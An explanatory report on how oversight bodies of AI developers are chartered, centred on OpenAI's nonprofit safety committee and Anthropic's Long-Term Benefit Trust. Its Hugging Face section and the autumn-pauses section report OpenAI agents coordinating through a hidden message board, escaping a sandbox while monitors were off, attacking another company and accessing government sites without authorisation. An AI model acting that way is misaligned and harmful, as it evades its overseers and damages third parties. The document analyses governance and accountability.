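# Written charters and reserved powers for oversight bodies of AI developers

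## What is an oversight charter, and what documents make one up?

An oversight charter is the document, or set of documents, that sets an oversight body's duties, powers, membership rules and limits. In artificial intelligence (AI), these bodies oversee the companies that build the most capable models, including decisions such as whether to release a new model. Some are committees of a company's own board of directors, while others are trusts, separate companies or government institutes. An oversight body does not own the models and usually does not employ the people who build them, so its power over the developer depends largely on what its charter allows it to do and whether anyone can make the developer comply.

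Discussions of this subject often mention five bodies. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across the whole group. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, through a special share called Class T. Meta's Oversight Board rules on which posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. The AI Security Institute studies and tests advanced models for the British government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce.

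### The stack of documents

The charter of one of these bodies is seldom a single document. The SSC's authority begins with a resolution that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit signed in September 2024. A contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company adds a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The company's certificate of incorporation has a clause on what its directors may consider in such matters, and a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) refers to all three documents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has called on the company to release the resolution and the relevant language of the contract, which remain unpublished.

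Statute ranks highest and fixes the legal forms a company can take and the rules that apply by default. Anthropic explained when it announced its trust in 2023 that stockholders in an ordinary American corporation elect the directors, may remove them, and alone have the right to sue them. The certificate of incorporation ranks next. A company files this founding document with the state to set out its purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Bylaws are the more detailed internal rules on meetings, officers and committees.

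Certificates are useful to outsiders because the state will provide copies. Willison (2026) compared the certificates that a researcher had obtained from Delaware and found that Anthropic had reworded its public purpose. The 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later version up to 2024 referred to humanity's long-term benefit.

Both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned share offering, describes the duty in these terms. OpenAI's *Our structure* likewise states that a PBC, unlike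 a conventional corporation, has to advance its stated mission. But the duty does not rank the interests, and it gives the public no way to hold directors accountable for how they balance them. Anthropic gave this lack of accountability to the public as its reason for adding a trust.

The trust is a purpose trust, an unusual kind that serves an aim rather than particular people. In a normal trust, those people, the beneficiaries, can go to court if the trustees misuse the property held for them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the law needs someone else to enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Delaware law lets the trust agreement name its enforcers, and that the agreement names the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Neither the company nor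 these stockholders represent the public.

Board resolutions, committee charters, contracts and policies are lower down, and a company can write or change them with fewer formalities. The table shows the usual position for each layer under American law and includes the AI cases where they differ or where the details are known.

| Text | Who can amend it | Who can enforce it | Can the public read it? |
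|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Courts, and the officials or private parties to whom the statute gives that right | Yes |
| Certificate of incorporation | Directors and stockholders together; at OpenAI, some clauses also need the nonprofit's written approval | Chiefly stockholders, in court | Yes, through the state |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and usually directors as well | Chiefly stockholders, in court | Listed companies must file them; private companies may keep them private |
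| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names; Morley and colleagues describe three routes at Anthropic, one of which bypasses the trustees | At Anthropic, the company and qualifying groups of stockholders | Usually not |
| Board resolution or committee charter | The board that adopted it | Mainly that same board | At the company's choice, unless listing rules require it |
| Contract | The parties, jointly | The parties, in court | Usually not |
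| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator and the company, jointly | Either side; for OpenAI and California, in the Superior Court in San Francisco | Often; California published its agreement with OpenAI |
| Company policy | The company alone | Nobody outside, unless a statute attaches penalties | Often, for safety policies |

The documents that matter most to an overseer are often not public. The post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written shortly before the company filed for its offering, established from Anthropic's certificate that the trust elects four of seven directors. The certificate contained no way for other shareholders to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a voting agreement mentioned in the certificate was public.

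One layer can also make another harder to change. A board can normally rewrite its own resolution at the next meeting, but OpenAI's nonprofit must now give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar duty to notify Delaware of significant changes in corporate governance. Notice is weaker than a consent requirement, but it prevents the board from quietly taking away the committee's authority.

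Company policies show the reverse problem, since a firm can have two of them with different legal force. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its own policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 the company also published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and with a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain points out that a breach of the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, and that this framework is the narrower of the two. For example, it omits the commitment to stop further development once a model reaches a critical level of capability. The group reads this as a retreat. At the least, the omitted commitments lack the statutory backing that the others have.

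Most developers' policies commit to little board oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on board-level oversight. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver received 90%, Anthropic received 25%, and the other nine received 10% or less. These scores measure written commitments, not conduct, and they go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic lost marks for having no designated risk committee, but by October 2026, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its board had a safety and risk committee of two directors.

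### Duties, limits, powers and delegation

The provisions in these texts fall into a few basic types at every layer. A duty is something the body must do, such as review a company's safety practices. A scope limit states which matters the body may or may not deal with. A reserved power is a decision that the text keeps for a named body, so nobody else can validly make it alone. Delegation means handing a task or decision to another person or organisation while remaining answerable for it, as a board does when it sets up a committee.

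These provisions depend on one another. Without a reserved power, a body with a duty to review can report a danger but cannot stop it. The duty matters too, because a body without one could leave its power unused without breaking any rule. Scope limits can determine how much the other provisions matter. The SSC's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words. The committee has a much smaller job if they cover only the release of finished models than if they also cover training runs and internal tests.

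The power to appoint and remove people gives an oversight body indirect control over a company's decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints every director of the operating company, and Anthropic's trust elects most of that company's directors, but the directors make the decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* makes this point about the trust. Under the powers described in Anthropic's prospectus, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to elect directors who were willing to do so. That takes time, and a decision about a release may have to be made sooner.

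Approval rights and veto rights both give the overseer power over the decision itself, but they differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing. Under an approval right, an action may not go ahead until the overseer agrees to it. For example, OpenAI's operating company needs the nonprofit's prior written approval to sell its material assets. Under a veto right, the action goes ahead unless the overseer objects. The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI's board roughly this kind of right, since the board may reverse a decision by the company's leadership. If an overseer fails to act because it is busy, badly informed or short of members, the action is therefore blocked under an approval right but proceeds under a veto right. A veto is also worth little if the overseer learns of the action after the company has taken an irreversible step.

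For that reason, charters usually include rights to receive information, though these rights don't give the oversight body power over any decision. Anthropic's trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse on certain grounds, including customer confidentiality and clearly unreasonable expense. The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one example. The trustees cannot forbid such a transfer themselves, but they can try to act through the directors they elected.

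The power to consent to amendments protects an oversight body's other powers, because whoever can rewrite the charter can delete them. OpenAI's nonprofit must approve any change to the article that states the company's mission. In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers instead let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement, as a "failsafe" for an experimental design. The details have since changed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

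### Design choices for an oversight board

A company that wants to create an overseer has to settle these matters in advance, along with more mundane ones. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives an early list of them. It defines an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and groups the choices under five questions.

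The first question is what the board is responsible for. The board could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review risk management in general, interpret the company's ethical principles, serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, or do several of these.

The next choice is whether the board is legally part of the company. An internal board gets information more easily and understands the company better, but management can disband it, and its members have little protection if they give unwelcome advice. An external board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding, which is why Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one. Their main example of an external board is Meta's Oversight Board. Meta funds a purpose trust and appoints its trustees, the trust funds a limited liability company, and that company contracts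 the board's members, which puts some distance between Meta and the people who judge its decisions.

The choices about membership include who appoints the members, how they leave, how many there are, what expertise they need, how much time they give and whether they are paid. Two controversial appointments to Google's external advisory council on AI set off petitions among employees, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that no member should be removed for the substance of a decision. Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms, which can be renewed twice.

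The fourth question is how the board decides, which covers majorities, quorums, who can call a meeting, and whether the outcome binds the company. According to the paper, a high quorum or majority can bias a board towards inaction. The effect of inaction depends on the board's power. If the company needs the board's approval, a board that cannot muster a quorum stops it from acting, but if the board only has a veto, the company can go ahead. Even binding decisions have limits in the paper's account, since a contract can expose the company to liability for ignoring the board, but the board cannot physically make it obey. When the paper was written, Meta's was the only ethics board with binding powers, and members of the others had to rely on persuasion, publicity and resignation. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned in 2022 after the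 company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

The last element is resources, meaning money, information and outside expertise. Direct funding gives the company leverage over the oversight body, so the paper favors indirect arrangements. Meta, for example, paid several years of funding in advance into the Oversight Board's trust. The board's budget was about $20 million a year.

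The list is based on reasoning and a handful of cases. Nobody had measured whether some board designs reduced risk more than others, and the paper does not claim otherwise. The list also tends to treat release as the decisive moment, which later work has questioned. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) covers models that a company uses internally before, or without, releasing them. It recommends three documents (a frontier safety policy, a policy on internal use and an oversight framework) and two bodies to apply them, an internal deployment team and an overseeing board that could consist of independent outside experts. The case for this wider scope grew stronger in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A board that reviewed only releases would have had no occasion to examine that evaluation beforehand.

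The most useful addition since 2023 is a test of whether a power exists in practice. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want developers to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that has been used or tested under independent observation. If the stop has been neither used nor tested, the developer should say so. They regard an untested stop authority as "a claim, not a fact". They would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge than the number of stops, because changed decisions are better evidence of control.

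The 2026 test would expose a board that has never affected a decision, which is an important improvement on the earlier list. A company could make a defensible choice on every item in Schuett and colleagues' paper and still have such a board. The test is only a proposal, though, and its three questions don't cover how members are chosen or how they vote, where the earlier list is more helpful. Neither covers who may amend the charter.

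## What powers does OpenAI's nonprofit hold over safety, and how have they been used?

California and Delaware negotiated the powers that OpenAI's nonprofit now holds over safety, and the chair of its safety committee has testified in court about using them. Before the negotiations, the nonprofit managed OpenAI's whole commercial business. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn the nonprofit into a charity for health care, education and science, with no control over the business. The two states' attorneys general, who supervise charities, pressed for a different plan, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation. The terms are in the memorandum of 27 October 2025 between OpenAI and the California Attorney General. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with similar conditions.

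Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions by the company. The group considers the resulting structure much better than the one OpenAI proposed but weaker than the old one. The nonprofit no longer manages the business as a whole, but it still chooses the directors and has some authority over safety and security.

### Choosing directors and approving changes

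The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, which only the nonprofit's own board can decide to give up. While the nonprofit holds these shares, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can also remove directors, although shareholders other than the nonprofit may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit appoints the replacements, so investors can't choose new directors, but they can remove directors they think put the mission too far ahead of returns.

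The memorandum with the California Attorney General also lists six things that the PBC may not do without the nonprofit's prior written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission;
- sell material assets or go through a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually means a merger or a sale of the company;
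- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares.

These approval rights protect the nonprofit's position as the controlling owner, and none of them directly concerns the training, testing or release of a model. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so largely the same people request and grant approval.

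### Authority over safety and security

The memorandum exempts safety and security from the usual balancing of interests in a PBC. On these issues the directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. This restriction is in the certificate of incorporation, so the directors can't drop it by resolution. It also covers decisions by the SSC's members.

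Money could still influence a decision under this rule. The nonprofit held 26% of the PBC when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. A director could sincerely argue that a richer foundation can do more for humanity, and the memorandum doesn't clearly rule out that argument.

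OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024 as an advisory group of directors and senior staff, led by chief executive Sam Altman and other board members, as Observer reported in *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024). Altman left later that year. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* that the SSC had become an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria. The nonprofit's directors had defined the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September 2024.

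The memorandum with the California Attorney General preserves that authority and adds a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. The contract must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security, consistent with the practice before the restructuring. Another clause confirms that the SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release.

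The clause about thresholds is important because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of capability. The clause lets the SSC stop a release without showing that anyone broke a rule. Otherwise, management could argue that the SSC has no grounds to object once a model has the prescribed safeguards. Yet the framework, which OpenAI had last updated in April 2025, still didn't mention this power when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September 2026.

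The SSC has to act to halt a release, so a release could go ahead because the committee is busy or badly informed. Only the approval right protects against this, and the memorandum doesn't explain what makes that right "effective". The word could mean that the PBC needs formal consent before every covered action, or only that management brings some decisions to the committee and by custom does not overrule it.

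The SSC's power over training and internal testing is less clear than its power over release. The 2024 resolution has the SSC oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", which includes work on unreleased models. But the memorandum expressly allows it to halt only releases. Whether it can also stop a training run or an internal test depends on how broadly "mitigation measures" is read.

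The memorandum also requires the committee's chair to be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the PBC's board. The chair may observe all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives all information that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, held the position at the time of the restructuring and has kept it.

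### Resources, notice and enforcement

The memorandum gives the nonprofit a strong claim to the help that a committee of outside directors needs to examine a company's models. Under a separate services agreement, the PBC must provide, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC can't end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent. However, the nonprofit has to ask for the support, and the memorandum sets no minimum budget or number of staff.

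The nonprofit must also give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start until the notice contains all the required information. The Attorney General may hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the reasonable cost to the nonprofit. The memorandum sets no minimum period for the notice of changes to the SSC's own authority.

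None of these changes requires the Attorney General's approval. To stop one, he would have to persuade OpenAI to reconsider or go to court, which the memorandum names as the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can terminate the agreement alone. The state agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told it was accurate, and it reserved all its rights.

Delaware's conditions mostly duplicate California's. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same control over directors, the same mission-only rule and the same authority for the SSC. Delaware mainly adds a second public enforcer, so one office can still act if the other loses interest or changes its policy. Under Delaware law, the Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and her office considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". California's authority comes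 from its supervision of charities that operate or hold assets in the state.

Both states also required the PBC to adopt the principles of the OpenAI Charter, an older public statement by the company. In it OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting another safety-conscious project if that project comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. *Not For Private Gain* argues, however, that the promise would have to be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't there.

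### What the public cannot read

Neither the September 2024 resolution nor the services agreement has been published, and the public can read only the phrase of the resolution that the memorandum quotes. OpenAI had to give the California Attorney General the contract that contains the approval right and must send him any material amendment, so the state, unlike the public, can check what the SSC may do.

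The scope of the SSC's powers is hard to establish. The mission-only rule applies to safety and security issues, including everything the SSC's members do in that role, and the SSC has authority over actions relating to safety and security. Each provision depends on the other for its meaning, because the memorandum does not define "safety and security" in either. The memorandum also ties the approval right to the SSC's practice before October 2025, which OpenAI had not described in detail.

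Kolter interprets the remit broadly. He told the Associated Press, in an interview The Independent published as *Who is Zico Kolter?*, that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not just existential dangers. The article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. This indicates which harms the committee considers, but not which business decisions need its approval. Not For Private Gain, for example, has asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Such a contract could raise serious safety questions even if OpenAI released no new model as part of it.

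OpenAI's planned share offering could also affect these rights. The company's finance chief has told employees that it will be public in 2027 or sooner. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's control over directors and the SSC's contractual rights would continue after the offering. The memorandum would require notice to California if the company reduced the rights of the Class N shares. For the SSC's contract, it requires only that OpenAI promptly provide any material amendment, unless the amendment also changes the committee's authority.

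### Delays before release

In his November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter said the SSC could request delays until the company had taken certain safety measures. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. He also said the agreements with the two states largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

Kolter was more forthcoming six months later as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, had sued the company, alleging that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable mission for profit. According to the transcript of 12 May 2026 quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information or data before its final review. He reported no pushback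 when the committee used its authority.

This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC affects what OpenAI does, and its reference to a final review suggests that the committee does review models before release. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the quoted testimony doesn't identify the models or give the length of the delays. It also gives no dates, so the two requests may have come before the memorandum, in which case they would be evidence about the older arrangement.

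Management may not have pushed back because it fully accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily tolerate. A short delay for more testing is much easier for management to accept than the cancellation of a major product. There is no public example of the SSC stopping a release that management was determined to make.

### The Hugging Face incident

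The SSC's known interventions all concern releases. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, however, began in an internal test, when OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software). Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures, independent investigators and press reports.

Agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating through an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. About 700 of some 1,200 agents then took part in a weekend-long attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained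 administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning had not run on these evaluations.

OpenAI's staff therefore made at least two decisions that a safety committee might have wanted to review. They let the evaluation continue on 27 June, and they resumed testing on 7 July after an incomplete repair. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC heard about either decision, or about the message board. If the committee had reviewed the arrangements for such tests earlier and left staff to run them day to day, its review missed serious weaknesses in the sandbox and the monitoring. If it never reviewed them, the company treated a dangerous evaluation as not needing the committee's attention.

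The memorandum would not necessarily have brought the problem to the SSC. The chair's right to information mostly covers what the PBC's board receives. If engineers don't understand a warning, or their managers don't pass it on, neither the board nor the chair will learn of it. The approval right has a similar weakness, because someone inside the company has to recognise that an action needs approval. Some of OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' communications in May but did not understand their significance. The memorandum has no rule requiring staff to report certain events to the SSC, such as any escape from a sandbox. Such a rule would depend less on their judgement.

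OpenAI said in July that the SSC would oversee the investigation. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released an independent investigation the same day. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what the committee knew beforehand and what it did in response, and the group found no public answer in its September review.

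### Staff for the committee

The SSC's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants and run its general operations. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Its public plans have focused on philanthropy. It promised to give away $1 billion within a year and to recruit an executive director to oversee the grantmaking (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026).

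Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC, indicated in his *Musk v. Altman* testimony that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. He said that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. This division of labour is arguably reasonable, because the people who understand OpenAI's models best work for the PBC and the services agreement entitles the nonprofit to their help at no cost. A second research department would be expensive and might have less expertise.

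But the SSC needs staff to check the company's work, which is a smaller job than repeating the research. If all its information and analysis come from PBC employees, it depends on the people whose decisions it is supposed to question. Even a few analysts who answered to the committee could follow up incident reports and commission outside tests between its meetings. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He adds expertise to the committee but can't replace a permanent staff.

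*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from a year after the deal, claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the SSC properly. The text doesn't support this, because it obliges the PBC to provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs and doesn't mention staff for the committee. If the nonprofit never asked for analysts, the PBC may not have broken the agreement, and the failure would be the nonprofit's. Not For Private Gain is more cautious and rates the PBC "potentially noncompliant" with this clause.

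### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI slowed its work several times after the incident. In August it paused many training and evaluation jobs involving its Astra models, which it thought might have a critical level of cyber capability. In September it paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it announced that it was delaying the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

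NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. NPR did not mention the SSC in connection with the delay or the training pause.

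OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), similarly presents the pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's choices. It describes safety reviews of research, internal use by employees and external release, and says the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. It is encouraging that this places internal training and testing within the committee's possible oversight, but "may be" is much weaker than a requirement for approval. A blog post doesn't change the contract, and the wording could simply be loose. Still, if OpenAI needed the SSC's consent before each of these stages, it could easily have said so in the post.

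The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety, but we can't credit them to the nonprofit without more information. The SSC may have asked for them in private. Management may equally have acted without such a request, under pressure from its researchers, the public and government.

The PBC's annual report on its mission could clear up some of this. The memorandum requires a public report at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain expected the first in late October 2026, around the anniversary of the restructuring. None had appeared when the group published its review in September. The group has asked OpenAI to state in the report when the SSC used its authority, what resources it had and how it learned of incidents. The memorandum doesn't require these details, only that the company demonstrate progress toward its mission. The Conversation's *OpenAI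 has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* points out that the board of a PBC decides which benefits and harms to report.

### California's lawsuit

In May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, a coalition that includes Economic Security California asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to look again at the nonprofit's governance and evaluate whether it provided independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project. Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models.

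Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, "without proper oversight" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

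The defendants include both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC it oversees, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The case is in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes, but the press accounts mention no claim for breach of the memorandum. They describe claims for public nuisance and unfair competition, which can apply to other businesses too. The state may have chosen these claims because they don't depend on what an unpublished contract means or on what the SSC knew. The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach, whereas in this suit Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's business practices and make it give up profits from the alleged conduct, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

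The dispute also raises doubts about how much the memorandum helps the state obtain information. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give it timely information about its operations. Bonta nevertheless served a subpoena in September. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, even a regulator with a signed agreement and regular meetings could not find out what had happened inside the company without going to court.

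## What does Anthropic's trust control, and who can override it?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can only choose and remove directors, who decide whether to release models, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself. The trust's influence depends on how many board seats it controls and who can take that control away. Anthropic changed the rules on both when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

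Anthropic planned to issue a powerful new voting share to its founders immediately before its public offering closed. An offering closes when the buyers pay for their shares, normally within a day or two of the first trades. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). On 19 November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* still described Anthropic's $79.4 billion of the proceeds as money the company expected to receive.

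### One share and five trustees

The trust holds a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's prospectus, this share lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the authorised board seats. The share has no economic rights, so the trust gains nothing when Anthropic's value rises, and it has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share has no expiration date.

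Five trustees decide how to use the share. Anthropic's board picked the first five in 2023, and the trustees have chosen their successors since. They serve one-year terms and, according to Morley and colleagues, must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. In October 2026 one seat was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

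*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they can't use their share to run the company. Anthropic had a similar role in mind from the start. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it expected the trustees to focus mainly on extreme events and long-range issues. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than put speed to market above everything else.

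The trust's advance notice of certain actions can be short. An earlier version of the certificate of incorporation gave the trustees five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the voting power. AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, suggested that the threshold should have been closer to 2%. Five days might be enough for the trustees to replace a director, but it leaves little time to examine a complicated transaction.

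### How the trust gained its majority

In 2023 Anthropic had five directors. The trust was to elect one of them, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Accounts of this timetable differ because the certificate set a deadline but let fundraising bring it forward. Anthropic said publicly that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The certificate set the final step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Fundraising did bring the date forward. AI Lab Watch, which obtained the certificate from Delaware in 2024, dated the second seat to July of that year and the third to November.

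The trust was slow to use these rights. AI Lab Watch noted that the trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the choice of Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, until May 2024.

By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four. Kreps had resigned in May, and loops found his seat still vacant on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis; and, by process of elimination, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three, elected by shareholders, were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi. The certificate let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For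 about five months, therefore, the trust had elected only half the sitting directors, despite its right to elect a majority of the board, and management would have won an evenly split vote.

### The amendment rules before the offering

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, the trustees could also agree on a change with the directors. Finally, the stockholders could use their failsafe.

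The certificate that AI Lab Watch obtained gives the thresholds for amending the clauses on the Class T share. Stockholders could meet them in either of two ways, and the thresholds rose a year after the final phase-in date.

| Period | Separate approval by each group | One combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of general voting power, excluding Class T |
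| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | 85% of general voting power, excluding Class T |

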